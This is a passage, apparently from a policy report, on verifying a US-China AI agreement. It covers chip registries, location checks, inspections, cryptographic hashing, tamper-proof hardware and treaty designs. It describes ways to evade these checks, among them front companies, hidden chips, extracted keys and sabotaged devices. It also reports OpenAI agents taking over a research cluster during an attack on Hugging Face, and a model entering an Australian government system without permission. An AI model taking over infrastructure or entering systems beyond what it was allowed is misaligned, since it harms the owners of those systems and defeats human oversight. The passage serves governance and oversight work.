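That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The country could use fewer chips for longer, but 10,000 would need 290 days and 1,000 would need nearly eight years, by which time the model would be out of date. A country that cheats to keep up in a race therefore has to run many chips at once.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow the chip through testing and packaging to a known data centre. China makes some AI chips itself, so its factories would have to take part.

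Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small, innocent owners, but a million chips would be enough for about 35 runs of the size in the example.

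A registry can also contain false names. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even if each chip did only a third of the work of a chip in the example, together they could carry out more than 20 such runs at once.

### Locating chips

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive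 sooner, so to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, they would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a device in Singapore.

Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100 chips, with a median accuracy of about 60 miles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the idea. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to tell a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city. The cost is modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and that Nvidia would only have to update its chips' built-in software.

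The largest deployment so far is Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide count. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use the software, but it gave no start date.

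A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would go further and require security checks on advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was considering the bill in November as part of its annual defence legislation.

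Nvidia's requirement and the bill both apply only to chips outside the United States. They could help the US government catch smugglers, but they would not help China detect a secret training run in Texas. A treaty would have to apply the same checks to chips inside the United States, using servers that both countries trust.

A cheat could also disconnect a chip from the network. Chips that break stop responding too, so the sensible response is to ask to see the chip. Even when a chip's location is known, its user may not be. An article in Tech Policy Press, which opposes tracking, notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

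### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could start with a country's list of its chips, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose the country has moved 1% of them to a secret site. The chance that any one chip is where it should be is 0.99, so the chance of finding all 300 in a sample of 300 is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The inspectors will therefore find at least one chip missing about 95% of the time. Their chance of doing so depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the total stock, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. If a country declares 2.9 million chips, 1% is 29,000, just enough for the run described above. If it declares 10 million, the same 29,000 are only 0.29% of the total, and the inspectors need to check about 1,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one missing.

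Inspections would also turn up honest mistakes. If the records are wrong for one chip in a thousand, a check of 300 chips will find at least one discrepancy 26% of the time. If a chip is missing, inspectors should therefore check a larger sample before accusing anyone.

The calculation fails if the country knows which chips the inspectors will ask for, or has time to bring them back. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill accepts "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for. Inspectors need to choose chips at random and arrive at short notice.

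Finding a chip in its rack doesn't show what it has been used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore give inspectors continuous access at first. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If inspectors could not establish that chips were being used within the rules, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Switching chips off is crude, but it works even if every more sophisticated way of verifying their use fails.

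The number of large sites looks manageable for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Visiting 1,325 sites monthly would take about 16,000 visits a year, close to the number of ships that European and Canadian ports inspect. But the estimate is probably too low, and the same research put the number of sites with room for just 100 H100s at 10,000 to 30,000. A 16-chip limit would cover even more sites.

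Software could help inspectors decide where to look. Ansari reports that in tests on ten types of model, programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who disguises the training.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Rivals can use cryptography to check a declared run without receiving the model. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can give a rival the hash of its weights without revealing them, and can't later substitute different weights because their hash wouldn't match.

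An inspector could use hashes to check a training run in four steps:

1. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and immediately sends the inspector a hash of each.
2. After the run, the inspector picks a few intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the saved weights, code and data for those intervals onto a sealed computer that both sides trust, and repeats the training.
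4. The computer reports whether the result matches the next hash. The inspector sees only the answer.

This would expose a developer that had lied about how it trained the model. It would miss a run on chips that the developer never declared, and it would not show whether the training was safe. Large computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so a small mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the developer cheated. Ansari found that these methods still need research.

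*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each outside cable would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later demand the data behind any hash for checking at a secure site. Optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, would let the data centre's owner confirm that only hashes reached the inspector. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would reveal it about 96% of the time.

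Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the device but have not built it. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, which seems very cheap for what it could show. The device is meant to make it hard to send the results of a secret run out of the building unnoticed, and it depends on guards and cameras to stop someone from carrying them out on a disk. It would not stop the run itself, which leaves a gap for loss of control, because a model could be dangerous while it was still inside.

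Hashes could also show whether the tested model is the one in use. Evaluators would record the hash of the model they tested, and the chips running the deployed model would report the hash of the weights they loaded. Some AI chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running, a process called attestation. In April 2026, however, Ansari reported that the secure mode attestation relies on did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. A matching hash also would not show whether the developer had since given the model new tools or permissions.

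Prototypes exist, but at a scale far smaller than frontier training runs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that trains a model and produces a signed record of the data, settings and result, which an outsider can check for later changes. It handles fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious plan is to build verification into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and prove that the chip had not run a particular forbidden computation. If someone broke into the case, the device would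 erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

The rules would be software, so countries could change them without replacing the chips. This is the main advantage over a simple counter, and it would suit a standard whose thresholds have to change every year.

But countries would first have to trust the device. China and the United States would each suspect that a device designed by the other contained a backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests designing it together or using two security processors, one from each side. The device would lock if the processors gave different answers, so a country could not cheat by exploiting a hidden flaw in only one of them. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

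The greater obstacle to on-chip controls is the time they would take to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work began in earnest now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting existing hardware, which could shorten the wait. An agreement in the next few years would have to rely mainly on in-person inspections of facilities.

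### Satellites, spies and whistleblowers

None of these methods finds an undeclared data centre. Satellites can find the largest ones by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s might occupy only 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling towers normally found on much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

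The secret run in the example, with 29,000 chips, would use about 29 megawatts, which would make it visible to a satellite unless the country took steps to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than published research suggests.

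Insiders could reveal activity that satellites can't detect. Builders, electricians and researchers all have to know something about a secret project, and five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. But insiders may come forward late. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood the scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A 17-year delay would be far too long for AI, and a secret AI project could be far smaller, with fewer people able to expose it.

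### Cheaper training

As training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to find smaller sites. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold improvement each year. At that rate, the training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about seven months, 1,000 in less than two years and 100 in a little over three. Satellites would no longer detect the site once it needed only 10,000 chips. Some frontier models already take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and a run of 10^25 operations would need only 2,900 chips for 100 days.

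A developer could also spread a training run across many small sites. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so this doesn't yet show that anyone could train one that way.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that governments should track chips rather than rely on spotting rogue data centres. This is persuasive for new chips, because inspectors can check any chip that is registered at the factory and stays under supervision, however small the training run becomes. It doesn't help with chips that have already disappeared, and their number will probably grow until a registry exists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail. A registry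 would therefore be worth starting before governments agree on how to use it.

### Research that needs few chips

Some of the most important AI advances might come from a small experiment or from thought alone. Checks on large training runs would miss these advances, and each one could make the next forbidden run cheaper.

Scher and colleagues accept this and would also ban certain research, including work that made the agreement harder to verify. Verifying a ban on research is much harder than counting chips. Inspectors could interview scientists and track where they work, but only two of the eight proposals include such tracking, and both have the same lead author. Tracking would also seriously intrude on scientists who had done nothing wrong.

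A new idea for training a larger model is of limited use without the chips to apply it. The need for chips is less reassuring if AI systems do the research, because a data centre full of agents running experiments could look like one serving ordinary customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, since a model in that kind of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for a customer. Inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, which developers want to keep secret.

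### Rules that a chip can't check

A chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether a sandbox is secure or a model is trying to deceive its developers. Until people agree on how to measure these things, they can't program a device to enforce rules about them.

Automatic checks could still cover narrower facts. A chip might one day prove that a developer ran an agreed test on a particular model and got a particular score, without revealing the model. People would have to decide whether the score was good enough. Scher and Thiergart also sketch how countries might verify that all frontier development follows a safety case. But this would show only that a developer kept to its safety case, not that the safety case was sound.

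If OpenAI's data centre had used the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, there would have been a reliable record of the agents' traffic to Hugging Face during the July attack. An inspector could have examined that record weeks later, but the device would not have recognised the attack or stopped it.

### Abuse and hacking

Hardware that lets a foreign government watch or disable chips could also be used as a weapon. Nvidia has argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill's text does not allow it to be read as requiring a kill switch. That answers the objection to the bill's location checks, but some of the treaty proposals include remote shutdown.

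If Washington could switch off China's chips by itself, it could cripple much of the Chinese economy in an unrelated dispute. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would prevent this, but either could then veto a shutdown of its own chips. Hardware that only reports what a chip has done avoids both problems and looks much easier for rivals to accept, though they would have to penalize violations by other means.

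Reporting hardware can still be hacked. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, for example, which is Intel's secure area for ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster in July. Monitoring software would be hard to trust if it ran on the same machines as the model.

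Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into. It may be enough for a break-in to leave traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That deters a government that fears being caught, provided inspectors check the hardware often enough.

Someone could also sabotage the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged devices, this would catch at least one about 63% of the time. Inspection works less well against someone trying to steal a model, who might need only one sabotaged device. That device would have a 99.9% chance of escaping inspection.

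## Could the United States and China be bound by the same standard?

Inspectors and sealed devices can only check promises that governments have made, and by early December 2026 the United States and China had promised each other very little about AI. Most frontier developers work in one of the two, so a standard that bound only one country would leave much of the risk uncovered.

### What the two governments have agreed

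American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, recounts.

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). None of this was a treaty, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and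 Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, described an ambitious agenda before the next meeting. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

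Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. The public accounts of the meeting contain no threshold, test or duty for any developer.

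The military promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so they could keep it even while a research model escaped from a laboratory. Even for military use, requiring people to be "involved" is a weak safeguard, because they can still act on an AI's mistake. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, recounts an example from CNN's reporting. In spring 2026 an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. People were involved throughout, but aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. A useful rule would have to state what the person must check and how much time they must have.

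Both governments endorse human control in general terms. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two leaders could therefore keep agreeing on the principle without accepting limits on what their countries' developers may build.

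### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far. Bessent wanted it to cover risks such as runaway agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told the Chinese broadcaster that he understood it was already running, while Bessent still described it as something to establish in November.

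The Huxiu column also identifies a dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. If each country decides alone, it can keep quiet about its own embarrassing incidents. If the United States decides for both, China will object that the arrangement is unequal.

A case from June shows why the definition matters. During internal training and evaluation, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients, and later apologised. Australia is an American ally, but if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and could reasonably have taken it for espionage. An early warning from the US government would help, but the government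 can't give one until the company has told it, and the company may not know at first. In July, Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI did.

The Cold War offers a model for a better definition. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed on a list of events that required notification. For example, each side had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in advance of any missile launch beyond its borders in the other's direction. An AI version could list events such as a model copying its own weights or entering another country's systems without permission. Officials would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart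 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The companies at the Security Council

On September 23, the day Xi arrived in Washington, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Anthropic's Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI.

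The American government disagreed with its own companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain will seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year.

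The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. However, the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council could not bind either of them against its will.

### Four designs for an agreement

The first main proposal starts with democracies. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI and offer other countries a share of its benefits in return for their support. His September 2026 plan begins with evaluators inside companies, and under it, too, democracies would agree among themselves before reaching agreement with authoritarian states.

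Otto Barten, who co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024 and developed it the next year with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin. Its strictest duty, to halt unsafe training, would apply only when AI came too close to loss of control.

Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to lead an immediate halt to dangerous advances.

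| | Coalition of democracies | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Agency on the nuclear model | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Democracies first; others join if they accept the terms | At least the United States and China | As many countries as possible | The United States and China first, then everyone else |
| Obligations | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Audits above a compute threshold; a halt to unsafe training when danger is near | Submit the most capable projects to inspection and safety rules | No training above 10^24 operations and no research towards superintelligence |
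| Inspection | Members' own regulators and embedded evaluators | A network of AI safety institutes | International inspectors | Tracking of chips, with continuous access to large sites |
| Response to a breach | Loss of chips, models and markets | The institutes can order a pause; members put pressure on outsiders | Probably a report to the Security Council | Sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort |

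The coalition's main advantage is that it could start without China's consent. But China has little reason to join a coalition whose founders aim to stay ahead of it, and its developers would not be bound while it stayed out. The members could also slow down only as much as their lead allowed. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, the coalition couldn't pause for several years without losing its lead.

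Barten's treaty is politically clever because governments can sign it without agreeing on the risk. A government that doubts AI will ever become uncontrollable can sign because it expects the halt never to take effect, while a worried government gets a commitment before the emergency. The difficulty is deciding when to declare that the danger is near. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of one company's progress. Countries would be arguing over similar numbers with much more at stake, just when winning the race looked most valuable.

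An agency would have permanent expert staff and a duty to treat its members alike. But the IAEA can't punish a breach itself, and its board instead reports it to the Security Council. Under the same arrangement, a new agency could expose an American or Chinese violation but not penalise it.

MIRI's threshold is far stricter than any existing one, at a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. At the chip speed used earlier for a secret training run, 290 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days at a site too small to detect by satellite. Scher and colleagues therefore set a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, since 16 would take about five years to do the same. Their agreement would let people go on using existing models, but they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

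### What keeps countries to their word

No world police force can enforce these agreements. Countries still keep many treaties, often because they value the other side's restraint and would risk losing it if they broke the treaty themselves. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and the United States then stopped sharing data about its own missiles.

Reciprocity depends on quick detection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company stays careful if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. For governments the calculation changes if cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds. The cheat gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one, compared with 3 in every round for keeping the agreement. If *d* is the value of a round relative to the one before, keeping the agreement is worthwhile only when

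*d*^*k* ≥ 1/3.

Suppose each round is a month and a government can hide cheating for a year. It will then comply only if *d* is at least 0.91. If it sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will win the race for good and make the agreement irrelevant, its *d* is at most 0.9, so it will cheat. If inspectors would catch the cheating within three months, *d* would need to be only 0.69, and the same government would comply.

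The threat of losing benefits can make a state comply where reciprocity doesn't. After a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA defected in 1988, the United States made Taiwan end its secret nuclear weapons research. Taiwan could not refuse because it depended on American protection. China does not depend on the United States in this way.

Sanctions, such as the market bans and chip limits discussed earlier, impose a new penalty on the target, but they also harm the governments that apply them, and the target may adapt.

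Threats are the most dangerous way to hold both countries to a standard. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one state dominance over the others, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think fear of sabotage could deter a reckless bid for superintelligence. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is a precedent. But Iran recovered fairly quickly and, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten its attackers. Sabotage also requires knowing where the project is and when it is about to succeed, and a government that guessed wrong might start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre.

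### The nuclear record

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and forbids the other members from acquiring them. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear power and accept IAEA inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American alliances also made many countries feel they didn't need a bomb.

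Libya belonged to the treaty but violated it by buying centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, already in talks with Britain and the United States, gave up the programme that December and gained relief from sanctions. Intelligence agencies had detected the programme, which IAEA inspectors had missed. In 2011 NATO countries helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, which gives other governments less reason to accept a similar bargain.

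North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded to see two more sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1993 the Security Council called on it to comply but didn't impose sanctions. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Strict sanctions since then haven't made it disarm.

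IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, but they learned how large its secret programme had been only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. An AI agency would need similarly wide access from the start.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fourteen years passed between North Korea's first inspections and its first test, which left time for negotiations, a freeze and several changes of policy. An AI developer may need only months to train its next model. Unlike stolen enriched uranium, stolen model weights can also be copied without limit.

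Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear power than in AI. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can check the enrichment level. The same AI model that helps a laboratory design medicines may also be one that could escape. Its developer expects to earn billions from it, so giving it up would cost more than giving up a weapon that nobody can sell.

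The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires little of the strongest countries. An AI standard would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, which makes it closer to the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had and could count, but did little to stop either side from researching better ones.

In one respect, a government has less reason to cheat on a standard for AI loss of control than on a nuclear weapons agreement, because it would control a bomb it built in secret but may be the first victim of an AI system it can't control.

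### The case that rivalry rules out an agreement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case forcefully in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months might become permanent. Each would expect the other to break out of any agreement and would want to do so first. He therefore wanted the United States to secure a lead, part of which it could use to take more time on safety.

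An agreement could also do harm if one country complied less than the other. Journalists, lawsuits and employees who talk would make cheating riskier for an American company than for a Chinese state laboratory, so identical rules could slow the United States more. Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strong if the leader can control what it builds. A lead doesn't protect the United States from its own models, and the July attack began at an American company. The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. The Huxiu column cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which users preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one in only about 55% of direct comparisons. These preferences may not reflect important differences in skill, but they don't suggest that the United States is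 years ahead.

### The case that shared fear makes it possible

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the Chinese broadcaster that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one. He argued that no country wants AI to take over either. If both governments believed that rushing could cost them control of their own systems, they would gain less from rushing than from being careful, and they would be in a stag hunt. Trustworthy checks might then be enough to hold both to the same standard.

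The United States has tried to help a rival with safety before. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks that prevent soldiers from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly in the hope that the Soviets would install similar ones. A safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the AI dialogue might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Methods for isolating test agents would be a good candidate, though some techniques for controlling models could also make a rival's models more useful.

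The weakness in Hinton's argument is that it requires both governments to be afraid at the same time. China's leaders have reason to dislike systems they can't control, since they already require chatbots to avoid forbidden political content. Trump's public dismissals of the risk suggest he considers losing to China the greater danger. An incident could change his mind, but an agreement that waits for one may come too late.

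### The case for a ban first

A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

The best argument for starting with a ban is that inspectors can count chips and operations without judging whether a model is safe. Westover makes a similar argument for simple limits. Waiting would also make a ban harder to enforce, because training is becoming more efficient.

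A ban would have to stop rivals while both expect large benefits from continuing, including medical ones, and people would die for lack of any treatment it delayed. The condition for lifting the ban, broad agreement among scientists, is also vague. The statement is a petition, so it can reasonably leave this open, but a treaty would need a way to settle the matter if the United States decided that scientists broadly agreed and China decided that they didn't.

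### Proposals from China

Chinese scientists have supported more specific measures than their government has. In Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers, including Bengio, in proposing that each country create an authority to detect and respond to AI emergencies. An international body would connect these authorities and press every country to adopt a minimum set of measures, including registering models and agreeing on tripwires, or warning signs that trigger a response. The Chinese scientists were not speaking for Beijing, but the overlap with Western proposals suggests that specialists on both sides could accept a technical standard.

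The Chinese government puts more emphasis on who makes the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run economic news site 中国经济网, argues that people must control AI and that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation.

China's strongest argument concerns equal treatment. US chip controls apply to Chinese developers no matter how careful they are, and the US trade representative kept those controls off the agenda in September. Beijing can fairly ask what it would gain by accepting an American threshold. But equal treatment would also require Chinese laboratories to accept the same inspections as American ones, and neither the Venice proposal nor Li's settles whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese laboratories.

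### Countries outside both camps

Most countries have had little part in these discussions. A UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives for its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

Countries that do not lead in AI would suffer from a global loss of control as much as the countries that caused it. They also fear that the leaders will use safety rules to protect their lead. Under MIRI's proposed limit, a university in Nairobi that bought 17 H100s would have to accept international monitoring, although it had done nothing to create the danger. India made a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised the weapons of countries that had tested before 1967 and forbade everyone else's. One of its senior ministers later called the system "nuclear apartheid". India never joined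 the treaty, and it tested bombs in 1974 and 1998.

The United States and China could begin a halt without waiting for 190 other countries to join, but a developer could then move to any country that stayed outside the agreement and had enough chips. Whether the agreement works therefore depends partly on whether other countries think it is fair enough to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology suggests offering them access to capable models and computing power, along with votes on how the rules change. The two powers could draft the first text much faster than the whole UN could, then let other countries amend it rather than only sign it.

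### Secret military projects

Governments are most tempted to exempt their own armed forces. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and Trager and colleagues designed their international organisation for civilian AI alone. The White House accord binds companies. A standard that exempted military AI would let a government continue its most dangerous project by moving it to a military laboratory.

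Military demand for AI is also growing. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the American military "AI-first", according to the Chinese broadcaster. Commanders have a strong reason to hide their best systems, because an enemy who understands a weapon can prepare for it, and they have more power than a company to silence staff and refuse inspectors. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Soviet spies had known about it for years by the time Harry Truman learned the details, after he became president in April 1945. A rival's intelligence service may therefore find a secret AI project before any inspector does, though a project with a few hundred staff would offer it fewer sources.

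Arms control methods could partly solve the problem of inspecting military AI without exposing secrets. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath covers that hid their design. An AI inspector could count the chips in a military data centre, and perhaps read a sealed meter that recorded how many operations they had performed, without learning what the model was for. This could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but it would not show whether the military had isolated its agents properly or reveal an undeclared site.

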